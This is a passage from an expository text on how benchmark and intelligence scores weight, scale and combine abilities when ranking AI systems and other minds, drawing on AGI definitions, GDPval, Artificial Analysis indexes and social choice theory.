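Correlated abilities make the choice of weights matter less, but this effect is weakest when the minds being compared are of different kinds. Suppose that calculation and movement correlate at 0.5 both among people and among a set of robots. If the people are on average two standard deviations better at calculation and the robots two standard deviations better at movement, the correlation in an equal mix of the two groups is −0.25. An equal-weight total of the two domains correlates with calculation alone at 0.87 within either group, but at only 0.61 in the mixture.

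Haznitrama and colleagues found signs of such a difference between people and language models. They gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, in text and in images. The models' average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which one completes a grid of patterns, had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). Another test was a search task that requires remembering which boxes one has already opened. People's scores on it did not differ significantly between text and pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one version that used only images and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. Across the versions of the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower where people had more difficulty. For the other eight models, this relation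 was close to zero or negative.

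## Setting the weights

Even when abilities are correlated, the builder of a score must still choose weights if the minds being compared are close in ability or different in kind. The weights can be based on program length, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, or on the similarity between tasks. Most scores in use take a simpler approach, counting every ability equally or weighting abilities by economic value, by how often each kind of task comes up, or by the builder's own judgement.

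### Equal weights over a list of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They derive ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities and give each one 10% of the score. A system with full marks in all ten scores 100% and counts as AGI. These are the published scores, in points out of 10 for each ability:

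| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
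| Total | 27% | 57% | 30 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in some, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. The threshold for AGI doesn't depend on the weights either, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. The weights do affect scores between 0% and 100%, such as the 57% that seems to put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI.

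That figure depends on how the list divides memory. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory gets 30% of the weight and reasoning gets 10%. If those three were combined into one and the resulting eight abilities counted equally, GPT-5 would score 65% and GPT-4 29%. The weights within each ability are also uneven. Planning a sequence of actions gets 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly.

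Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to the senses and movement and divides the other half among four cognitive abilities. A system with no body and full marks in those four abilities would score 50%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability definition with taking its structure from a theory that the definition's proponents can't revise to suit themselves. But they still choose the weights, how to combine the scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, storing no long-term memories. They recommend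 publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Later researchers have reused the scores in other ways. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalizes uneven scores across domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the leading model's scores as data, except those for vision and hearing.

### Economic value

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on paid work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, usually five, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's results with a human's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1,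 the best system in the 2025 results, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of the tasks.

Wages determine which occupations are on the list, but not how much each one counts. The public set has five tasks for every occupation, and the headline result is a plain average, which, as Jo and Wilson point out, treats all items as equally informative. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has 1/44 of the weight. A task worth about $13 of a professional's time counts as much as one worth $4,114.

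Weighting by economic value could mean several things. The table gives three sectors' shares of the nine-sector total, calculated from Patwardhan and colleagues' figures.

| Sector | Share of value added | Share of tasks | Share of the occupations' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Retail | 8% | 9% | 19% |

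Suppose one system succeeds on 60% of the real estate tasks and 40% of the professional services tasks, another does the reverse, and they are equal elsewhere. They tie on GDPval. The first would score higher if the weights were based on value added, and the second if they were based on wages.

Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that require talking to other people or extensive unwritten knowledge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 additional tasks covering 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but says this larger set isn't weighted by GDP either.

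A deeper problem with weighting by wages is that they depend on how scarce a skill is. If AI made an occupation's work very cheap, its wages would probably fall, and the score would then count that work for less even though the AI was still as good at it. Economic weights are therefore better suited to forecasting jobs than to comparing minds. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

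### How often each problem comes up

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure that he called pragmatic general intelligence, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. He thought that Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights had too little to do with the environments and goals that matter to real agents. Leaving out his treatment of time, the formula is

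pragmatic general intelligence = sum of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g) over all environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V(μ, g) is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal there. A second version also divides by the computing resources the agent uses.

The formula lets a builder set the weights by counting tasks instead of arguing about which domains matter most. Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a warehouse are calculation, 30% language and 60% movement, while in a tax office the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. Mind A then scores 4.8 in the warehouse and mind B scores 8.2. In the tax office, A scores 8.85 and B scores 5.2.

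Goertzel leaves ν and γ for the user to supply, so the formula can't produce a score until someone chooses where to count frequencies. Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance. Airline pilots spend almost no time dealing with engine failures, but nobody would weight that skill by the time spent on it. Whoever builds the score can use γ to give more weight to the goal of handling engine failures, but must then judge how much it matters.

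An agent can score well on this measure by being extremely good at a few common tasks, so Goertzel measures breadth separately. He takes the share of the agent's total that comes from each combination of environment and goal, and calculates the entropy of those shares:

breadth = −sum of share × log₂(share)

Breadth is zero if the whole total comes from one domain, and highest if all the shares are equal. With the three domains weighted equally and resources ignored, the breadths of A, B and C are 1.38, 1.49 and 1.49 bits. B and C tie exactly because both get 50%, 30% and 20% of their totals from the three domains, though in a different order. Yet B dominates C, so breadth can't be used as a score of ability. It also fails the splitting test, because if the builder splits movement into two identical halves that share its old weight, B's breadth rises by 0.5 bits and A's by only 0.14.

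### Editorial judgement

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by editorial judgment. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1, from November 2026. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25% of the score. These categories contain nine tests with unequal weights. The largest weight is 15%, given to tests such as AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects.

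The weights have changed repeatedly in 2026:

| Version | Agents (later "knowledge work") | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0, October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first and last rows look alike, but the categories contain different tests. For example, version 5.0 moved a test of reading long documents from the general category to knowledge work. The company's own version of GDPval counted for 20% of the index in June and 10% in September, and was removed in October.

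Artificial Analysis wanted the June version to emphasize tasks in which a system acts on its own. It wanted the September versions to resemble real work more closely, include more private questions and contain fewer tests that the best models had nearly mastered. These reasons explain the direction of the changes, but not why agents should count for 34% rather than 30%.

Small changes in the weights can affect which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Fable was ahead on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, and on a test of office automation. Shifting weight from AA-Briefcase to Terminal-Bench would have favoured Astra. In October the company removed SciCode from the score.

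Totals from different versions aren't comparable either. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests, even though the models hadn't become worse.

### Nominal and effective weight

All the weights discussed so far are nominal weights, the multipliers that a builder assigns. A domain's effective weight is its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much the minds' scores differ in that domain. The difference between two minds' total scores is the sum of each domain's multiplier times the gap between their scores in it. If a vision test and a reading test have equal multipliers, and two minds differ by 40 points on vision and 4 on reading, vision contributes ten times as much to that sum.

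The imbalance can look even larger across a whole group. If scores on the two tests are uncorrelated and vision scores are ten times as spread out as reading scores, the total is in effect a vision test, correlating at 0.995 with vision and only 0.10 with reading.

A saturated benchmark, on which the leading models all get nearly full marks, has almost no effective weight because their scores barely differ, as Krakauer explains. The same is true of a test that everyone fails. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed together have 30% of the nominal weight but contribute nothing to GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4, while mathematics, reasoning and hearing, also with 30%, contribute 19 of those points.

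Sometimes a conversion formula contains a hidden weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The test has a nominal weight of 15%, so that lead adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the test's influence without changing its published weight.

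### Standardizing the scores

The usual remedy is to standardize each domain's scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every domain has the same spread. Equal multipliers then give each domain about the same influence in a typical comparison, unless some domains correlate more strongly with the rest.

But the result now depends on who else is in the group, as comparing A and B shows. They tie in language, so only the other two domains matter. The last row of this table adds a fourth mind to the group, a calculating machine with 20 bits in calculation and none in anything else.

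| Comparison group | A's lead in calculation | B's lead in movement | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 2.00 | Tie |
| A, B and C | 1.99 | 1.97 | A |
| A, B, C and the calculating machine | 1.16 | 1.86 | B |

The leads are measured in standard deviations. The machine's score widens the spread of the calculation scores, so A's lead in calculation is fewer standard deviations than before, and B overtakes A although neither one's raw scores have changed.

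A builder can prevent such reversals by standardizing scores against a fixed group, as IQ tests do with a sample of people. That group then permanently determines the effective weights. If the group consists of people, who all do arithmetic very slowly compared with a computer, a computer may score thousands of standard deviations above their average in arithmetic, and the other domains will barely affect its total score.

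Standardizing also magnifies noise. If every model gets between 94 and 96 of 100 questions right, a two-question difference counts as much as a 40-point gap on another test, even though it may come from luck or a mistake in the answer key. Replacing a saturated test is often better than standardizing its scores.

### From a purpose to a set of weights

These problems are easier to handle if the builder starts from a decision the score is meant to inform. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, for example, describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Suppose a hospital wants software to write up doctors' notes. The candidates get 96% to 98% of drug names right and score 40 to 80 out of 100 for readability.

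1. **State the purpose.** The hospital wants notes that are safe to act on and quick to read.
2. **Derive the weights from it.** The hospital asks how much readability it would give up for one more percentage point of accuracy on drug names. It settles on 40 points, so the multipliers are 40 for drug names and 1 for readability.
3. **Check the effective weights.** The widest gap in drug names is 2 points, which is worth 2 × 40 = 80 in the total. The widest gap in readability is worth 40 × 1 = 40. Drug names therefore have up to twice the influence, which the hospital finds reasonable.

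If the hospital had simply set the weights at 80% for drug names and 20% for readability, the widest gap in drug names would have been worth 1.6 and the widest gap in readability 8. Readability would have had five times the influence of drug names, despite having a quarter of the published weight.

A low effective weight is sometimes appropriate. If all the candidates got 98% of drug names right, that test would rightly have no effect on the choice between them. The hospital should still keep the test in the score, because the next candidate might get only 90%.

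## Combining scores that use different scales

The hospital could add accuracy to readability because it had decided what a point of each was worth. Such multipliers work only if a one-point gap means the same amount anywhere on a domain's scale. Many scores don't meet this condition, and averaging them anyway may produce a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

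In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a chess tournament | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Who did better |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | A new zero and a new unit | Whose lead is larger, and by what factor |
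| Ratio | Time in seconds | A new unit only | Whose score is twice as high |

The winner of a tournament may have finished half a point or five points ahead of the runner-up, so the difference between first and second place doesn't show how large the gap in skill is. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. The change from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the change from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero point is a convention.

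Abilities estimated with item response theory are on an interval scale, because the analyst chooses both the zero and the unit. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. If Epoch AI had set the two models' scores at 50 and 30, the same results would have put GPT-5 67% higher.

Bits of optimization power form a ratio scale within a domain. Zero bits means that every possible outcome is at least as good as the one the mind reached, and only the unit, set by the base of the logarithm, is a convention. Someone who doubts that equal numbers of bits are equal amounts of ability, and trusts only the order, could just as well use percentiles. A percentile here is the share of possible outcomes that are worse than the one the mind reached, so percentiles rank results in the same order as bits.

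### Four ways to average two minds

Mind A scores 12 bits in calculation, 6 in language and 3 in movement, and mind B scores 4, 6 and 10. We can average these scores with equal weights in several ordinary ways.

The arithmetic mean of the bits is (12 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 7 for A and (4 + 6 + 10) ÷ 3 = 6.67 for B.

A 12-bit result is at the 99.98th percentile because only one outcome in 4,096 equals or beats it. A's scores convert to percentiles of 99.98, 98.44 and 87.50, which average 95.3. B's convert to 93.75, 98.44 and 99.90, which average 97.4.

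The geometric mean is the root of the product of the scores, here a cube root because there are three domains. It is ∛(12 × 6 × 3) = ∛216 = 6 for A and ∛(4 × 6 × 10) = ∛240 ≈ 6.21 for B.

The minimum is 3 for A and 4 for B.

| Rule | A | B | Value to A of a little more movement, relative to the same gain in calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of bits | 7 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of bits | 6 | 6.21 | 4 |
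| Mean percentile | 95.3 | 97.4 | 512 |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | Unlimited |

The last column is the exchange rate between movement and calculation at A's current scores. Under the geometric mean, a 1% gain in any domain has the same effect. A's movement score is a quarter of its calculation score, so a 1% gain in movement takes a quarter as many bits, and each bit is worth four times as much. Under percentiles, each extra bit in a domain halves what is left to gain there. A has nine more bits in calculation than in movement, so a bit of movement is worth 2⁹ = 512 times as much as a bit of calculation.

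The mean of bits treats each extra bit as equally valuable, however far ahead a mind already is. That suits someone who can divide up the work and give A only sums. The mean percentile gives little credit for improving an already high score, since going from 10 to 12 bits adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to a domain's score, while going from 3 to 4 adds more than six points. The minimum suits a job in which any weak step spoils the result, such as working out a route, reading an address and carrying a parcel there. The geometric mean is a compromise that counts strengths but gives more weight to weaknesses. B ranks first under the last three rules because its profile is a little more even than A's, though B is hardly a generalist.

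Bits and percentiles put results in the same order, so a builder who trusts only that order has no basis for choosing between the first and third rows, which rank A and B differently. The minimum gives the same ranking with bits and with percentiles, but it still requires a common scale across domains, because finding A's weakest domain means comparing its movement score with its calculation score.

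### Changing the units

Suppose someone records calculation with natural logarithms and leaves the other two domains in bits. This multiplies every calculation score by 0.693. The arithmetic means become 5.77 for A and 6.26 for B, which reverses their ranking. The geometric means become 5.31 for A and 5.50 for B, so B still leads by 3.6%. Changing one domain's unit multiplies every mind's geometric mean by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking.

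Computer engineers had this problem in the 1980s, when they compared machines by running several test programs on each. They often divided each running time by a reference machine's time for the same program, then averaged the ratios. Suppose one computer needs 1 second for the first program and 1,000 for the second, and another needs 10 and 100. If the first computer is the reference, the second one's ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so it looks about five times slower. If the second is the reference, the first one's ratios are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so the first looks about five times slower. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for such normalized results. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1, so the computers tie whichever is the reference.

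Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". His example compares three computers on two programs, each of which performs 100 million operations. Speeds are in millions of operations per second. The first computer needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second needs 110, a difference that users would notice.

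| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Second program | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the slowest computer first by a factor of nine. Only the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) matches the total times, because here it equals total work divided by total time. Smith also showed that, of three processors in Fleming and Wallace's paper, the one with the lowest geometric mean of times, and so apparently the fastest, had the longest average time.

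Smith is right about computers, because seconds spent on one program add to seconds spent on another. The sum of bits in calculation and bits in movement has no comparable meaning. If the score's purpose supplies a common quantity, such as the hours a warehouse robot takes to finish a shift's work, the score's builder should convert every domain to that quantity and add the results. Otherwise, the geometric mean at least removes one arbitrary choice, but it assumes that equal percentage gains matter equally in every domain.

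The geometric mean also requires a true zero. If everyone gets one extra bit in movement, the geometric means become ∛288 = 6.60 for A and ∛264 = 6.42 for B, which puts A ahead. Geometric means therefore don't suit interval scales with an arbitrary zero, such as ability estimates from item response theory. The arithmetic mean has the opposite properties, since adding a constant to everyone's score in a domain doesn't change the order, but changing the unit can.

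### Penalizing uneven profiles

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* treats the arithmetic and geometric means and the minimum as members of one family, the generalized means:

generalized mean = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The ranking of A and B changes when *p* is about 0.4.

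Instead of picking one value, Fourati averages the result over all *p* from −1 to 1. On the bits of A and B, this gives 6.02 and 6.22. He applied it to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with these results in percent:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
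| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(The published ability scores for GPT-5 add up to 57.)

Fourati's reason is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, so in his view a system that fails completely at one essential ability can't be general, whatever its average. This is a plausible condition for calling a system general. It is less convincing as a claim that a missing ability holds back the others, because GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite scoring zero for storing long-term memories. That claim has to be checked case by case.

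That zero also causes a technical problem, because a geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's 16% depends on this floor. With the published ability scores, a floor of a millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, a floor of a thousandth gives 31% and a floor of a hundredth gives 39%. So if GPT-5 went from zero to 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would rise by 24 points and its arithmetic mean by a tenth of a point. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. By the same calculation, its geometric mean would be 54%.

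The penalty also depends on where the builder draws the boundaries between domains. A zero has little effect when it is arithmetically averaged into a larger domain, but it can pull a geometric mean close to zero at any level where it is entered as a separate score. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged several skills to get each ability score, and GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to changed rules. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within each ability, using the original weights, reasoning fell to 19%, while vision fell from 40% and hearing from 60% to almost nothing.

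As outside support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 got 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the percentage a model gets right depends on the difficulty chosen for the test, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched a different column of the table.

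### Letting the domains vote

A builder who trusts no common scale can keep only the ranking of the minds within each domain and, when comparing two minds, count each domain as one vote for the higher-ranked mind. This loses a lot of information, because A's lead of 8 bits in calculation then counts no more than a lead of a hundredth of a bit. Between A and B, each gets one vote and language counts for neither. Both beat C by three votes to none.

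With three evenly matched minds, voting may not produce a ranking at all. Take three more invented minds, F, G and H.

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | F | G | H |
| Language | G | H | F |
| Movement | H | F | G |

F beats G in calculation and movement, G beats H in calculation and language, and H beats F in language and movement. Ranking them by the majority of domains therefore produces a cycle, with nobody first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

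Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same pattern in results from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects. They ranked models by accuracy, response time and length of output, rather than by domain. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. When they searched other sets of three measures and three models, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

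The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer voting rule avoids every such difficulty. With at least three minds and at least two domains, no rule that turns the domains' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every domain puts one mind above another, so does the overall ranking.
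- The order of two minds depends only on how each domain orders those two, and not on where any third mind comes.
- No domain is a dictator, meaning one that always gets its way when it puts one mind above another.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Ranking minds by calculation alone meets the first four conditions, provided ties are broken in some fixed way, but it makes calculation a dictator.

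Many benchmarks use the Borda count, which averages each system's places and fails the fourth condition, independence. Gordienko and colleagues used it to rank 15 models on world history, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's place on speed but not GPT-3.5's. At least one such reversal occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

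Arrow's theorem does not apply to adding up bits, because the sum uses the size of each lead and not just the order. A builder who refuses to compare sizes across domains has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

### What voting does to real leaderboards

Rofin and colleagues tried eight voting rules on three AI benchmarks, treating each task as a voter. Besides the Borda count, the rules included plurality, which counts only first places, and the Copeland rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats in one-on-one majority votes minus the number that beat it.

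On GLUE, a set of language tests with 30 entries on its leaderboard, humans came fifteenth by average score. They came second under plurality, because they had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, humans came first under plurality and the Copeland rule, though not by average score. No SuperGLUE entrant beat every other entrant in pairwise votes.

These results are a reasonable warning against claiming that machines have passed people because their average is higher. They don't show that people were ahead, since plurality ignores how badly an entrant does on the tasks it doesn't win. Plurality also works poorly for ranking all the entrants, and left 25 ties on GLUE. Even the Borda count, which counts every place rather than only first, had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the average score.

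Rofin and colleagues also measured how often the rules fail independence. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. On GLUE, the order changed an average of 8 times per run under the Borda count, 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, and never under the average score.

### When the votes do form a ranking

Arrow's first condition demands a rule that works for every combination of rankings, and real results may never include the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns, any of which guarantees that majority voting produces a ranking without cycles. (The first two also require an odd number of voters.)

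The first is single-peakedness, which means that one can arrange the minds along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks minds lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three minds, this holds exactly when one of them is never last. In the cycle above, F is last in language, G in movement and H in calculation, so no arrangement works. On questions about human ageing, two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 did fit the pattern, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was never last. That version beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

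The second pattern is group separability, which requires that any set of three or more minds can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. Dominated minds help produce this pattern. For example, A and B form one group and C the other, because every domain ranks C last. The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two voters disagree about at most one pair of minds.

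Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% when they replaced the results with random rankings. At least one of the three patterns held on every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. The choice of measures made a large difference:

| Three measures used | Single-peaked | Majority vote has no cycle |
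|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first row is less encouraging than it looks because its accuracy measures are nearly identical. They differ only in details such as whether extra text after the right answer counts as a mistake, so a vote among them produces few conflicts. A score that covers calculation, language and movement is probably closer to the last row, where about a fifth of the votes produced cycles. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted one of the three patterns, although 40 still gave a proper ranking.

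For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model, even if the models below it form a cycle. This identified a winner for another 21 OpenML datasets. If there is no such model, the builder can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. For 18 of the last 19 datasets, the shortlist excluded at least one model. With F, G and H, the shortlist contains all three.

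### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem holds for any finite number of voters but fails for an infinite number. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) used the infinite case to compare agents like those of Legg and Hutter. The environments are the voters, and a list specifies which sets of them are winning blocs. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning bloc.

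The list has to be what mathematicians call an ultrafilter, which means that it obeys four rules:

1. The empty set isn't a winning bloc.
2. Any set that contains a winning bloc is itself a winning bloc.
3. The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
4. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

The third rule prevents cycles. Suppose the first agent beats the second in every environment of one winning bloc, and the second beats the third in every environment of another. Then the first agent beats the third in every environment the two blocs share, and those shared environments also form a winning bloc.

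With finitely many environments, the same rule produces a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. This is because the environments shared by all the winning blocs also form a winning bloc, and the fourth rule ensures that this bloc contains just one environment. With infinitely many environments, this argument can fail, because there are ultrafilters in which no single environment is a winning bloc. Mathematicians call these free ultrafilters, and the economists Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that they correspond to voting rules without a dictator.

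Every proof that free ultrafilters exist is non-constructive, and Alexander notes that, in a precise sense, no one can exhibit an example. If the environments are numbered, for instance, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered ones must be a winning bloc, but not both. The proofs guarantee that some list of winning blocs settles this choice and infinitely many similar ones consistently, but they don't show what is on the list.

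Alexander describes an agent that acts like one agent if the first thing it observes is an even number and like another if that number is odd. In his scheme, its intelligence always exactly equals that of one of the two, rather than lying between them as one would expect, because either the even environments or the odd ones are a winning bloc. The choice of ultrafilter is therefore an extreme choice of weights, since it can give all the weight to one half of the environments and none to the other.

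In a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc. If one were, applying the fourth rule repeatedly would reduce it to a single winning environment, which a free ultrafilter cannot have. So an agent could beat another at chess, Go and a million other tasks and still count as less intelligent. The results of a finite test, however long, don't constrain the ranking at all.

Alexander counts only which agent earns more reward in each environment, so a lead of 10,000 units counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. He defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart with the same rules and rewards 10,000 times as large. This is the problem of units again, and Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on total reward only partly solves it, because the limit still allows environments with very small rewards. Alexander also concedes a gap in his use of the theorem. Kirman and Sondermann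 assume that voters may rank the candidates in any way in any election, whereas an environment's votes on different pairs of agents constrain one another. Other solutions may therefore exist, though he doubts they would be easy to find.

Alexander presents the scheme as a tool for proving general facts about comparisons of intelligence, not as a practical test. It shows that Arrow's conditions don't rule out every ranking of agents, but nobody could compute or check the rankings it permits.

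### Whether "more intelligent" needs a single scale

The philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden use the term "multidimensional adjectives" for words like "intelligent", "healthy" and "democratic", whose use depends on several underlying dimensions. People often make comparisons with these words without first agreeing on a unit of health or democracy, so a comparison evidently doesn't require a number for each thing compared.

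A single score requires some way of weighing the dimensions against each other, which is harder if they have different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024) study this problem in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and collective decisions. They discuss a theorem by Khmelnitskaya that might imply that such dimensions cannot be combined.

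Suppose a builder measures calculation in bits but has only a panel's ranking of essays for language. One mind leads by 8 bits in calculation, and the other wrote the better essay. If the builder scores the better essay as 1 and the worse as 0, the first mind has the higher total. If the builder scores them as 100 and 0, the second does, even though the ranking of essays is the same. A rule that gives the same answer under either scoring can't reflect how much better the essay was, so it can't weigh a given lead in language against a given lead in calculation. The builder could let calculation decide and use the essays to break ties, or do the reverse, but either choice makes one domain almost irrelevant.

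Hedden and Nebel propose a qualitative framework for comparing across dimensions. One way to apply it to minds is to have people judge directly how differences on the two scales compare. The panel members may be unable to put a number on the quality of either essay and still be confident that the gap in quality is trivial, and that 8 bits of calculation matter more for the work they have in mind. That judgement doesn't follow from the bits or the ranking, but it is as legitimate as the hospital's exchange rate between accuracy and readability.

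So "more intelligent" can make sense without a single scale, provided that someone can make such judgements and keep them consistent. The judgements need only form a partial ordering, which can leave A and B unranked.

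## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

Mind C ranks below minds A and B under any positive weights, but A's lead over B disappears if movement gains just three percentage points of the total weight. The totals of 21, 20 and 10 don't reveal this difference. A builder can find it as follows:

1. Look for pairs in which one mind dominates the other.
2. For each remaining pair, solve for the weights at which the two minds tie.
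3. Measure how much of the defensible range of weights favours each mind.
4. Repeat the test with other domain boundaries, scales and combining rules.
5. Report which pairs kept their order, and the range of ranks each mind can take.

### Dominance and the tie point

Dominance is tested first because a pair that passes needs no further testing. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a ranking by weighted sum holds under every possible set of weights exactly when the higher-ranked option scores at least as high on every component. If it scores lower on any component, putting all the weight on that component reverses the order. A ranking that passes also survives any change of scale that preserves the order within each component, so C stays below A and B whether scores are in bits or percentiles.

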